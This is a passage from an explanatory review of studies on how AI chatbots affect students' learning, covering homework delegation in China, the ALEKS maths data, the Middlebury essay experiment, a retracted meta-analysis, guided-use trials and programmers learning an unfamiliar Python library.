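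Nobody assigned pupils to work quickly or slowly, so making the fast group spend another 20 minutes on homework might achieve little. The time saved also looks too small to explain the whole loss. Pupils saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week out of 42 to 44 hours of classes and homework, which is 5 or 6 percent of their study time, against a 20 percent loss in exams. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that the same pupils were probably delegating other schoolwork too, and that skipping practice made later lessons harder to follow.

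The time measure is rough, and *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?* (Henkel, 2026) lists it among the study's limitations. A pupil who opens an assignment, eats dinner and then copies the answers from a chatbot would appear to have spent a long time working on it.

### Which pupils and subjects lost most

These are the estimated losses in monthly exams after six to ten months of AI use:

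| Group or subject | Loss |
|---|---|
| Social sciences | 27% |
| Science and maths subjects | 22% |
| English | 17% |
| Chinese | 9% |
| Lower secondary (grades 7–9) | 24% |
| Upper secondary (grades 10–12) | 17% |
| Top third by earlier exam scores | 24% |
| Bottom third by earlier exam scores | 16% |
| Up to 1 hour of AI a week | 5% |
| 5 hours or more of AI a week | 30% |

Younger pupils lost more than older ones, but the gap may have little to do with age itself. Teachers told the researchers that older pupils did more of their work under supervision and faced tighter limits on AI.

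Good earlier marks clearly did not protect pupils, and the strongest lost more than the weakest. Part of this difference could come from the scale. A loss of 24 percent means 24 percent of the overall average, and pupils with high scores have more points to lose.

The pattern by hours is consistent with AI causing the losses, but pupils who were already falling behind may have used AI more often.

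The differences between subjects are more puzzling. The largest losses were in politics and geography, but pupils said they used AI most for maths (66 percent) and English (55 percent), and only 30 to 40 percent said they used it for each of the other subjects. If AI lowered politics marks only for pupils who used it for politics, those pupils would have had to lose more than half their marks to produce the average loss of 27 percent among all AI users. Perhaps pupils who stopped doing maths homework became worse at studying in general, or pupils underreported what they used AI for. Or something other than AI may have lowered their marks.

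### Is a loss of 1.4 standard deviations believable?

The 20 percent loss equals 1.4 SD. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the bank's Human Capital Project, calls this extraordinarily large for education research and compares it with a gain of 0.31 SD in a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria. Harmful effects elsewhere are also smaller. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) discusses a randomised trial with 2,379 US undergraduates in which access to a course's AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD.

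Strömberg and colleagues reply that the 1.4 SD figure is partly an effect of averaging. Each pupil's monthly score is an average across seven or nine subjects. Someone who does badly in physics may do well in history, so these averages vary less between pupils than marks in one subject do. The averages have an SD of 14.7 points, so a 20-point loss is about 1.4 SD. In maths alone, the SD is 26.2 points, so the 22-point loss is 0.84 SD.

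That is the fairer figure to compare with other studies, and it is still huge. Strömberg and colleagues point out that their 20 percent is close to the 17 percent in Turkey, but the comparison is weak because a percentage depends on how hard the exam is. In SD units, the Turkish loss was about 0.2, so the Chinese loss in maths was roughly four times as large. Six months of delegated homework could well do more harm than one 90-minute session, but it is unclear whether it could do four times as much in a typical pupil.

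The averaging argument is also limited because the SD of 14.7 comes from all the monthly scores, including those that AI use may have lowered. In September 2022, the SD was about 10 or 11 points among pupils with records going back that far. By that measure, a loss of 20 points is closer to 2 SD.

The researchers found losses of about 20 percent with several different statistical models. Because teachers might have set easier exams in classes with many AI users, the researchers also looked separately at county-wide exams, which had the same questions in every school, and found a loss of 23 percent. Using these exams also partly addresses Henkel's complaint that the paper gives little information about the quality of the monthly exams. Never-users did no worse in classes where more of their classmates used AI, so this seems to have had little effect on the comparison group.

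Demombynes worries mainly about outside shocks. In parts of China, many parents move away for work, and their children's marks often drop. If some of those children also turn to AI, the method will attribute the whole drop to AI. Strömberg and colleagues answer that large drops hardly ever happened without AI. The marks of only five non-users in the whole sample fell by more than 20 percent over six months. Demombynes accepts that shocks can't be the main explanation, but thinks the true effect could be somewhat smaller than the estimate.

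Five is a surprisingly low number, though. Among thousands of teenagers followed for months or years, one would expect more to fall seriously ill, lose a parent or stop working. The 50-minute line is also oddly clean. Pupils copied homework from friends long before chatbots existed, so some non-users should have finished early. Both points make an independent re-analysis valuable, like the one Donohue and Christensen carried out on the Turkish data, but neither shows that the result is wrong.

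### The starting dates and the shrinking loss

The results depend on the month in which pupils said they had started using AI, which some had to recall from more than two years earlier. If pupils had given dates that were too late, their exam scores should have begun to fall before the reported start, and they did not. If pupils gave the date when they opened an account but began using it seriously later, the loss would seem to build up more slowly than it really did. Pupils may also remember starting at about the time their schoolwork changed. This error would be harder to detect, because the reported dates would line up with the falling marks whatever the cause.

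The earliest dates are the most doubtful. Strömberg and colleagues estimated that the loss in exam marks after exactly five months of use shrank from about 25 percent in early 2023 to about 16 percent in June 2025. The first estimate, for February 2023, concerns pupils who said they had started in September 2022, but OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until 30 November 2022. ChatGPT was banned in mainland China, although some pupils got around the block, and Doubao did not appear until August 2023. It is therefore hard to see which tool could have lowered these pupils' marks by a quarter by February.

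The researchers also followed a fixed group of pupils to check that the shrinking loss didn't just reflect a changing mix of pupils. This group's loss shrank in much the same way, which the researchers take as a sign that pupils or teachers were adapting to AI. But the pupils in this group said they had started using AI in October 2022, also before ChatGPT was released. The entrance-exam losses of 18 and 24 percent have a related weakness, since they come from pupils who reported starting by June 2023. The 20 percent loss in monthly exams depends less on these early starters, because most users began later. The 2025 loss of 16 percent is still serious, and is probably the best guide to AI's effect on pupils in this county by then.

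The loss per user shrank, but the county's total loss grew because many more pupils were using AI. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI had lowered the average exam score of all pupils, including non-users, by 3.4 percent over the two school years to June 2024, and by 9.9 percent by June 2025. The data come from a single county with classes of 50 to 60 pupils and intense exam preparation, so the size of the loss may differ elsewhere.

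### Detecting AI use without asking

In earlier work that Rismanchian and colleagues describe, more than half of the undergraduates whose coursework showed clear signs of AI use denied using it. Their own study of ALEKS, an online maths platform with more than four million users a year, relies on a difference between word problems and graph problems instead of asking students whether they used AI. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer in seconds. For a graph problem, the student would have to send the chatbot a picture and then redraw the graph by hand in ALEKS.

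This is another difference-in-differences comparison, between kinds of problem instead of pupils. In 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025, the time students spent on word problems began to fall after ChatGPT's release and kept falling, while the time they spent on graph problems stayed steady. If students had become faster or lazier in general, their times on both kinds of problem should have changed together.

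| Level | Change in time on word problems, relative to graph problems, by late 2025 |
|---|---|
| Grade 5 | no clear change |
| Middle school | −9% |
| High school | −31% |
| College | −27% |

FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that the typical time spent on a word problem fell from about four minutes to less than three. Here the older students' behaviour changed most, whereas in China the younger students lost most in exams. Supervision might explain both results, since American college students do most of their maths alone, while the older Chinese pupils did more of theirs with a teacher watching.

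Rismanchian and colleagues then looked at the placement tests that US colleges use to assign new students to maths courses. Students' times on word problems fell by 12 percent relative to graph problems when they took the tests unsupervised, but did not change when they were supervised. This is hard to explain without AI, or at least some other outside help that arrived at about the same time.

The evidence on learning is more limited. Many students take a first placement test, practise in ALEKS and then take another. For the second test, the researchers used only questions that the software had assigned at random, which left 6,698 supervised answers. By late 2025, the odds of answering a word problem correctly had fallen by 25 percent relative to graph problems (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 44 percent). In unsupervised tests, these relative odds rose by 85 percent.

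If 80 percent of answers were correct before, a 25 percent fall in the odds of a correct answer would lower that to 75 percent, because the odds would go from 4 to 1 down to 3 to 1. FutureEd reports a drop from about 80 to about 60 percent and calls it a 25 percent fall in the odds, but that drop would cut the odds by more than 60 percent. The estimate from the randomly assigned questions is the safer of the two, because it allows for differences between questions and for changes that affected both kinds of problem.

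The times and the unsupervised scores are strong evidence that students used AI, but weaker evidence that AI use caused the losses under supervision. For example, if students were also becoming worse readers, they would do worse on word problems but no worse on graphs. Rismanchian and colleagues acknowledge that they can't follow a student from delegated practice to a failed question, because the practice records and the placement tests come from different groups of people. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has been an intern there.

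*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) made a similar comparison between university courses whose work AI could easily do and courses where it was less useful. It found no robust change in average grades after ChatGPT's release. The results were also consistent with no effect after allowing for a possible steady divergence between the two kinds of course that began before the release. But course grades often include work that students do at home. If AI raised coursework marks and lowered exam marks, as it seems to have done in China, the average grade might hardly change.

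## Students who learned more with AI

In the Chinese county, the pupils who finished their homework fastest did worst in exams. Contractor and Reyes ran an experiment where students had almost nothing to gain from finishing early. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the US each had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it. Students who could use ChatGPT scored 0.28 SD higher than the others on a test taken without AI straight afterwards, and 0.21 SD higher a week later.

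### The Middlebury experiment

Each student got one of three topics at random: blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing. Few students knew much about their topic, and together they answered 30 percent of the questions correctly on a short initial multiple-choice test. They then received an introductory text of about 1,300 words and an essay question, such as which barrier to carbon capture is the most important to overcome first. They chose how to divide their time between reading, searching and writing. The students worked in one of two computer rooms, assigned at random. In one, they had ChatGPT open in a browser tab, running OpenAI's GPT-4o model. In the other, supervisors enforced a ban on AI.

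Everyone then answered five new questions without any help. A week later, 205 of the students came back and, without warning, were asked to answer ten more questions and write a second essay on the same topic, again without AI. Each correct answer and each point for an essay earned a ticket in a draw for thirty $100 prizes, so students had a reason to learn the material as well as to write a good essay.

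| | Average without AI access | Effect of AI access | Effect in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test straight afterwards | 56.3% correct | +7.2 points | 0.28 |
| Test a week later | 50.0% correct | +3.9 points | 0.21 |
| First essay, AI available (0–10) | 5.5 | +0.45 | 0.34 |
| Second essay, no AI (0–10) | 4.5 | +0.33 | 0.24 |

On a five-question test, 7.2 percentage points is about a third of a question. The two results from a week later are less certain than the first, since differences that large would occur about 7 or 8 percent of the time even if AI had no effect. But about 30 percent of the students with access never typed anything into the ChatGPT account, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that the effect on those who did was 0.41 SD on the first test and 0.30 SD a week later.

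Students with AI access were more likely to cheat on the first test by looking things up. The difference was 6 percentage points according to the supervisors and 10 according to the students' own later admissions. Without the students who admitted cheating, the effect falls from 0.28 to 0.15 SD, but Contractor and Reyes calculate that cheating explains only about a fifth of the gain. Nobody cheated on the second test a week later, so it gives cleaner evidence, although its estimate is less precise.

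Both tests measured knowledge of a topic, while never-skilling is more about failing to learn a skill. A student could learn more about CRISPR by asking ChatGPT questions and still not know how to write an essay after letting it draft theirs for three years. The second essay partly answers this objection, because graders preferred the essays of students who had previously had access to AI. But 35 minutes is too short to build writing skill or to prevent someone from building it.

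AI access didn't change how long students worked, but the share of time they spent writing fell by about 5 percentage points from 53 percent, and the share they spent reading and searching rose by about 4 points. They also enjoyed the task more. Unlike the Turkish pupils with the tutor version, who overestimated how well they had done, these students learned more without feeling that they knew more. Students without AI guessed that it would have raised their score in the second test by 25.5 points, more than six times the real effect, while students with AI guessed 3 points.

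### Seven students who only delegated

A research assistant read the chat logs and sorted the AI users by how they had used ChatGPT. Sixty-one percent had asked for explanations or feedback while doing the work themselves (tutoring use). Another 27 percent had done this but also had ChatGPT do some of the work. Only 9 percent had purely delegated the work. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations (SD), between each group and all the students who had no AI.

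| How they used AI (students) | First test | First essay | Test a week later | Second essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring use (46) | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Both (20) | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Delegation (7) | 0.29 | 1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

The bottom row looks like a small case of false proficiency. The delegators handed in by far the best essays, but their advantage was gone when they were tested a week later. With only seven delegators, that test result is consistent with anything from a loss of about 1 SD to a gain of about 0.5 SD, so the experiment provides very little evidence about how much delegation harms learning.

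The students also chose how to use ChatGPT. The delegators had answered 43 percent of the questions correctly before the session, compared with 27 percent for the students who used ChatGPT as a tutor. Nobody knows how the students would have done with a different approach.

The count of seven students in the delegation group is uncertain, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 put 18 there when it sorted the same logs. Contractor and Reyes classed 32 percent of AI users as delegators in the July 2026 version of the paper, but 9 percent in the October version. In the July version, AI access hardly changed the quality of the first essay, whereas the October version has a gain of 0.34 SD. The immediate test result barely changed between versions (0.27 and 0.28 SD), so it deserves more trust than the results on essays or types of user.

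Still, by either count, most of these students did not simply hand the work over to AI, while many in China apparently did. Middlebury students had less reason to, because they knew that a test was coming and that correct answers could win them money. They also couldn't leave until 50 minutes into the session, even if they finished early.

### A model of tutoring and delegation

Contractor and Reyes built a small economic model of this choice. A student decides how much effort to put into research, r (reading and searching), and writing, w. The effort produces knowledge, K, and an essay of quality Q:

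K = θr·r + θw·w

Q = w + φ·K

Here θr and θw are the amounts that a unit of each kind of effort teaches, and φ is how much of the student's knowledge shows in the essay. The student chooses r and w to make the following as large as possible:

ωK·K + ωQ·Q − (r² + w²)/(2μ)

The weights ωK and ωQ measure how much the student cares about knowing the material and about the essay's quality. The last term is the burden of effort. Because effort is squared, each extra unit adds more burden than the one before, and a higher μ makes all effort less burdensome.

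A student who writes the essay has two reasons to read. Knowledge is worth something in itself (ωK), and it also improves the essay (φ·ωQ). Writing has a third reward, because it adds to the essay directly. Setting the benefit of one more unit of effort equal to its cost gives:

r = μ(ωK + φ·ωQ)·θr

w = μ[(ωK + φ·ωQ)·θw + ωQ]

AI can enter in two ways. As a tutor, it raises θr, so that an hour of reading teaches more. Or the student can delegate and hand in an essay written by AI. Then nothing the student does affects Q, every term with ωQ disappears, and the student works only for the sake of knowing the material: r = μ·ωK·θr and w = μ·ωK·θw. (Some writing remains, such as taking notes.)

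Suppose that ωK, ωQ and μ are all 1, that θr, θw and φ are all 0.5, and that a good AI tutor doubles θr to 1. Without AI, r is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and w is 0.75 + 1 = 1.75, so K is 0.375 + 0.875 = 1.25. The same method gives the other rows.

| Invented numbers | Research, r | Writing, w | Knowledge, K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Delegation only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tutoring only | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.375 |
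| Both | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

Delegation cuts knowledge by more than half here because the student stops drafting and also researches less. Research effort falls from 0.75 to 0.5, since knowing more about carbon capture no longer improves the essay.

In the last row, the student ends up with the same amount of knowledge as without AI. Tutoring alone would have added 1.125. Delegation reduces that by 0.75, and by another 0.375 because a student who isn't writing the essay makes less use of the tutor. A researcher who compared this student with one who had no AI would find no difference and might conclude that AI has no effect on learning. Some null results in this field could have a similar explanation.

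The model also predicts when a student will delegate. With these numbers and no tutoring, the student's own essay would have a quality of 2.375, but the student will hand in an AI essay once its quality exceeds about 1.56, because that saves so much effort. Tutoring raises this threshold to about 2.03. Without tutoring, a student who cared twice as much about knowing the material would have a threshold of about 2.31. The threshold drops if the student has something better to do with the time, as students usually do at home. Few students delegated in the Middlebury computer room, possibly because they had nothing better to do there.

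This is a reason to doubt that better AI will fix the problem. Better AI may be a better tutor, which makes delegation less attractive, but it also writes better essays, which makes delegation more attractive. The model doesn't establish which effect grows faster.

Contractor and Reyes designed the model to fit what they had already found, and they built in the assumption that tutoring helps. The shift from writing to reading doesn't test the model very well, because tutoring and delegation both produce it in the model (in the example, writing falls from 70 percent of total effort to 54 percent with tutoring and 50 percent with delegation). The equations also have no 35-minute limit, so time saved on writing never becomes extra time for reading. With a limit, delegation might do less damage. But the few delegators at Middlebury don't seem to have used their saved time this way. They spent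 about 32 percent less time on reading and searching than the students who used ChatGPT as a tutor.

### Fourteen other experiments

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments. Each had to assign students at random, include a group without AI, test everyone unassisted and have at least 50 participants. On average, AI raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.29. The 14 include the Turkish experiment, so the pool isn't limited to studies with good results.

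However, the average combines very different kinds of AI help. The 14 studies include ordinary ChatGPT, hints for physics homework and a chatbot built around an economics textbook. Contractor and Reyes averaged the results within each study before combining them, so the two Turkish chatbots count as a single result. The interval of 0.08 to 0.29 describes only how precisely they estimated the average. A school that bought a chatbot could see an effect outside that interval, since the separate estimates run from −0.19 to 0.86.

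Six of the 24 estimates are 0.40 SD or higher, and all six come from studies with fewer than 200 students, two of them on dental students. The highest estimate from the seven larger studies is 0.34 SD. Small studies give noisier results, and researchers are more likely to write up the striking ones, so the true average may well be below 0.19 SD.

Most of the experiments were also short. Several were single sessions, others lasted one or two weeks, and none whose length Contractor and Reyes report lasted more than eight weeks. In the Chinese data, the loss took about six months to fully develop.

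One of the larger studies in the pool is the Nigerian trial, in which teachers guided pupils' use of Microsoft Copilot in after-school English classes. English scores rose by 0.24 SD, and scores in the school's regular exam rose by 0.21. (The figure of 0.31 SD in the previous section is probably this trial's overall score, which also counts skills with AI and computers that the programme taught directly.)

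### A retracted meta-analysis

A much larger estimate circulated for nearly a year. In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published a meta-analysis of 51 studies in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, a Springer Nature journal. They reported that ChatGPT improved learning performance by 0.867 SD, more than four times the pooled effect above. According to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted*, more than 500 later works cited the paper, and people in the educational technology business used it to promote their products. Wang and Fan themselves suggested that governments introduce policies to promote ChatGPT in education.

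The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026. According to Government Technology, the retraction notice cited only "concerns regarding discrepancies in the meta-analysis". The year before, in *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT*, Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic of the Arctic University of Norway had reported numerous errors in the data that Wang and Fan took from other papers, as well as problems with the analysis. Plagiarism Today's account of their critique adds that the meta-analysis's own chart of results implied an effect closer to 0.5 than 0.87.

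Correcting the arithmetic would not have fixed the problems in the individual studies. *Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) examined 46 comparisons from those studies between students with and without ChatGPT. Ten had no direct measure of learning and relied on measures such as self-reported motivation or confidence. In another eight, the ChatGPT group could still use ChatGPT during the final test.

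Those eight comparisons measured assisted performance. By the same standard, the plain chat in Turkey was a triumph.

That leaves 28 comparisons, and the ChatGPT group did better in 18. Lawson and colleagues then checked whether the two groups in each of those 18 had received the same kind of teaching, the same practice for the test and the same amount of time. They clearly had in only two and clearly had not in six, and the other ten were reported in too little detail to tell. Typically, one group gets feedback from ChatGPT while the other gets none. If the first group does better, the feedback may be the reason, and a teacher or an answer sheet might have worked as well.

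This standard is demanding, and a study that leaves out details may still have been done well. When Lawson and colleagues gave studies the benefit of the doubt wherever details were missing, 63 percent of the 46 comparisons passed. An unmatched comparison can also be useful, because a school with nobody to give feedback has to choose between ChatGPT and no feedback at all.

But the same weaknesses affect Deng and colleagues' widely read 2025 meta-analysis of 62 studies, which found an overall effect of 0.70 SD and drew on many of the same papers. Lawson and colleagues found 27 comparisons in it where students who had used ChatGPT did better on a direct test of learning taken without it, but only one of those comparisons had clearly matched groups. Students may well learn more with AI under some conditions, but most of the studies reporting very large effects can't establish this.

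### Giving students the same tool and different instructions

Giving everyone the same tool and randomly assigning how they use it is a better test than sorting the Middlebury chat logs. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments of this kind, including the Turkish one.

| Subject and place | What the steered group had | Gain over the unsteered group |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, Turkey | A prompt that withheld answers | 0.18 SD |
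| Econometrics, Chile | Emails on using the tool as a tutor | 0.21 SD |
| Construction engineering | A structured sequence of prompts | 0.78 SD |
| Reading, secondary schools | A requirement to take notes | 0.13–0.14 SD |
| Programming, Munich | A tutor that gave guided help | No clear gain |
| Esperanto, Nottingham | Brief written guidance | No clear gain |

The gains in four of the six studies are encouraging, but they are gains over students who used AI without steering. The Turkish tutor version only avoided the harm from the plain chat, and neither the guided programming tutor in Munich nor the guidance in Nottingham beat working without AI. In Contractor and Reyes's summary, only the engineering experiment shows a clear advantage over a group without AI. In that study, by Hou and colleagues (2026), students with structured prompts scored 0.86 SD higher than students who reviewed the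 lecture slides, while students who used the AI as they liked scored only 0.09 SD higher. The study had only 95 participants across three groups, so 0.86 could easily be an overestimate.

Gallegos (2026) conducted the Chilean study, *Guidance Over Adoption*, in a compulsory econometrics course at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez. Gallegos built a version of ChatGPT from ten semesters of course material, then ran two trials in one semester. Before the midterm exam, a randomly chosen third of the students received three emails encouraging them to use the tool. Before the final exam, a new random half received three emails about how to use it. The emails told students to work through problems step by step with the assistant, gave them prompts for generating practice questions and feedback, and urged them to check its answers.

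The first set of emails had no detectable effect on midterm scores. The second raised final exam scores by 0.21 SD and the chance of a passing grade by 12 percentage points. Scores improved on open questions that required structured reasoning, with no detectable change on multiple-choice questions.

Gallegos concludes that guidance matters more than adoption, and *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning*, a post on the website of J-PAL, a research network that studies poverty, suggests that access alone may not be enough. The second trial supports this, but the first provides little support. The emails in the first trial raised the share of students who used the tool by only 11 percentage points. Even if using it had improved a student's score by 0.3 SD, the average would have risen by about 0.03 SD, which is too small to detect among 303 students. The midterm result therefore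 doesn't rule out that the tool was useful but too few additional students tried it for the effect to show.

It is also unclear how the second set of emails worked. They increased the share of students who mostly used the tool as a tutor by 10 percentage points. If only those students had benefited, each would have needed to gain about 2 SD, which is not credible. Perhaps the ready-made prompts got other students to do more practice questions, or the true effect is smaller than 0.21 SD. Students in both halves could use the tool, so the trial doesn't show how either would have done without AI.

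The Nottingham experiment also used written guidance, but the guidance didn't improve exam scores. Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026) gave 572 students a 15-minute lesson in Esperanto and about 20 minutes of practice. Some had ChatGPT, some had ChatGPT with brief advice on using it to learn, and some could only browse the web. The advice made students paste fewer questions into ChatGPT, but both groups with ChatGPT still attempted fewer practice questions than the group without it.

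### What the useful kinds of help had in common

Withholding answers seems to prevent harm but produce little benefit by itself. The experiments with clearer gains generally gave learners something extra to do. The Chilean students had prompts for making practice questions, the engineering students followed a sequence of prompts, and the secondary pupils in Kreijkes and colleagues' (2026) reading experiment took notes. This fits the idea of desirable difficulties. These students may also simply have done more work, and the AI may have contributed little to the difference.

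Who controls the timing of help may matter as well. *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani, 2025) compared two versions of an AI coach in a 12-week chess training programme. One automatically gave tips at key moments. The other also let players ask for tips whenever they wanted. Players who could ask for tips learned less in the long term. Since this was the only difference between the versions, the freedom to ask must have been the problem. Chess players, like the adults who bought hints for logic puzzles, may ask before they have thought for long enough. Both groups had an AI coach, so this comparison can't show whether either learned more than players without one.

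An experiment in Berlin suggests that learners don't always need to try alone first, at least when reading. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) had 334 university students study two excerpts from an economics textbook. Students who had an AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher on an unassisted exam than students with only the textbook. Those who had to read alone for ten minutes before the tutor appeared scored 0.13 SD higher than the textbook-only group, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two AI groups may also be due to chance, but there was no sign that waiting helped. Reading a difficult text is unlike solving a problem because there is no answer to copy. A reader who gets stuck in the second paragraph may learn little in the next ten minutes without an explanation.

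The largest experiment in the pool took place during ordinary maths lessons in 48 grade 7 and 8 classrooms in Sierra Leone. Google DeepMind's LearnLM team and its partner Fab AI describe it in *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). Classes were randomly assigned either to have their usual lessons or to use Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini chatbot, in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. The AI classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on an unassisted maths test.

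Google makes the product, so an independent replication is desirable, but the team registered its plans in advance and analysed 1,423 pupils. Because the AI was part of existing lessons, pupils had no obvious way to use it to finish early. The Middlebury students were in much the same position. An eight-week classroom trial can't show how pupils would use the same chatbot at home, where they could use it to get their work done sooner.

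## Programmers learning with an AI assistant

Programmers at work usually want to finish quickly, while pupils in a supervised lesson gain little by finishing early. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks as fast as they could with a code library they had never used. The half who had an AI assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and scored about 15 points lower out of 100 on a quiz taken without it. Earlier experiments with beginners found no such loss.

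### An hour with an unfamiliar library

A library is a collection of ready-made code. The library in this study, Trio, helps people write *asynchronous* programs in the language Python. An asynchronous program can start several jobs and work on one while another is waiting. For example, it can request 100 web pages at once instead of one after another.

The participants had all used Python at least once a week for more than a year and had tried AI coding tools. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study, calls them mostly junior.

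Participants were randomly assigned to work with or without the AI assistant. The first task was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran, and the second was to fetch records and handle missing ones. Everyone had 35 minutes, written instructions with examples, and web search. The AI group also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution on request. Participants knew that a quiz would follow, but they were paid $150 regardless of their score.

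The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points. Some were about concepts, such as what happens to a parent task when one of its child tasks fails. Others showed a piece of code and asked what it would do or what was wrong with it. Shen and Tamkin left out questions that required people to write code, because anyone can look up syntax in seconds.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, or 0.74 SD. A gap at least that large would occur about 1 percent of the time if the assistant had no effect. With 26 people in each group, the true effect could be from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD. Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without, a gap of 17 percentage points. But 4.15 points out of 27 is a gap of 15 percentage points, and the chart on the same page as the summary shows the group without AI at about 65 percent.

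The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25. Four people without the assistant ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with it finished, so the difference would probably have been larger without the time limit.

In a pilot with 20 people, the assistant saved a lot of time and the quiz gap was 1.7 SD. Many people working without AI got stuck on ordinary Python syntax, so Shen and Tamkin added hints about it before the main study. In two earlier pilots, 25 to 35 percent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, a problem that also affects other experiments with developers.

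The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, objects to treating the paper as proof that AI makes people "slower and dumber". The paper doesn't prove that AI makes people slower, since the AI group was slightly faster on average. The participants also couldn't have got worse at Trio, because none of them had known it before, so the quiz gap is never-skilling on a very small scale.

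### What the errors taught

The gap was largest on the questions about finding faults in code (*debugging*) and smallest on those about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall gap. A plausible explanation is that the typical AI user ran into one error during the tasks, compared with three for the typical participant without AI.

Some of these errors were typing mistakes, but others helped people learn how Trio works. For example, a programmer has to put the word "await" before certain calls. Without it, Python sets up the job but never runs it, and prints a warning. People who see that warning have to work out what "await" does, which the quiz covered. The AI group saw far fewer errors of this kind. If the explanation is right, these errors were a desirable difficulty that the assistant removed.

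Typing out the assistant's code seems to have taught people very little. Nine AI users pasted the code and nine others typed it out by hand. Typing took longer, but the two groups had similar quiz scores.

### Six ways to use the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens and found six patterns among the AI users.

| Use of the assistant (people) | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
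|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code (4) | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code (4) | 35% | 22 |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly (4) | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code (2) | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together (3) | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts (7) | 65% | 22 |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 33 percent. The other 12 averaged 69 percent, slightly more than the people who had no assistant. This is not enough evidence to conclude that programmers who ask for explanations lose nothing by using AI.

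Anthropic warns that these comparisons don't show cause and effect. The groups are tiny, and people chose how to work, as the Middlebury students did. Those who kept asking the assistant to fix their code may already have been confused.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the assistant lowered everyone's score by 15 points, however they used it, and the stronger programmers all happened to choose the last three patterns. They should then be compared with the better half of the group without AI. If that group averaged 65 percent and its scores followed a bell curve with an SD of about 21 percentage points, as the study implies, its better half would average about 82 percent and its weaker half about 48. Taking 15 points off each gives 67 and 33, very close to the 69 and 33 that the AI users actually scored. The programmers can't have split that neatly by ability,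 so how they used the assistant probably did matter, but the study can't show how much.

At least some AI users noticed the problem. As a group, they reported less learning than the others did, and one wrote afterwards, "I feel like I got lazy."

### Beginners who lost little or nothing

In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues taught Python to 69 children aged 10 to 17 over three weeks. About half could use Codex, an early OpenAI model that turned plain English descriptions into code. Codex could solve 41 of the 45 training tasks if a child copied in the task description.

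| Average score | Trained with Codex | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code during training | 80% | 44% |
| Writing code a day later, no AI | 61% | 63% |
| Writing code a week later, no AI | 59% | 50% |
| Changing code a week later, no AI | 48% | 35% |

The children who had used Codex did far better than the others during training, but no better or worse the next day. They were ahead a week later, though that lead could be due to chance.

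In half of the tasks where they used Codex, the children handed in its code unchanged. But after every writing task, they had to modify the finished program without Codex, so those who had copied the code needed to understand enough of it to change it. This step may well be why using Codex didn't harm their learning, although the experiment had no group that skipped it. The Codex users also completed more of the course (91 percent, against 79 percent for the other children). As Contractor and Reyes point out, experiments that let learners choose how long to spend on a task can't separate how much they learn per hour from how they use their time.

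*AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) reports two laboratory experiments with students in Germany, nearly all of them new to Python. The students had 45 minutes to work through up to 24 short lessons, each with a practice exercise. Some could use ChatGPT during the lessons. Everyone took a 20-question test without ChatGPT before and after the lessons, and earned one euro for each correct answer on the second test.

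In the first experiment, with 107 students, those with ChatGPT improved by 5.4 questions and those without it by 4.8. In the second, with 69 students, the improvements were 5.0 and 4.2. Both differences could be due to chance. Each is about 0.2 SD, close to the pooled average in the previous section.

During the first experiment, the researchers noticed that the laboratory's computers were blocking copy and paste, so they ran a second experiment with it switched on. The average number of messages to ChatGPT rose from 4.5 to 7.7 per student, and the share asking for solutions rose from 42 to 64 percent. Students sent 42 percent of these requests without having tried the exercise.

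ChatGPT users who could copy and paste solved about 1.7 more exercises but answered about 1.4 fewer test questions than their progress would predict. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that students who ask for solutions cover more topics but understand each one less. The wider coverage is partly a matter of definition, because an exercise that ChatGPT solved counts as a topic covered. Overall, students who could copy and paste learned about as much as those who couldn't.

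Retyping the AI's code didn't help Shen and Tamkin's programmers, so blocking copy and paste probably works by discouraging people from asking for code. It is an easy way to reduce delegation, at least in a classroom where students have no other device.

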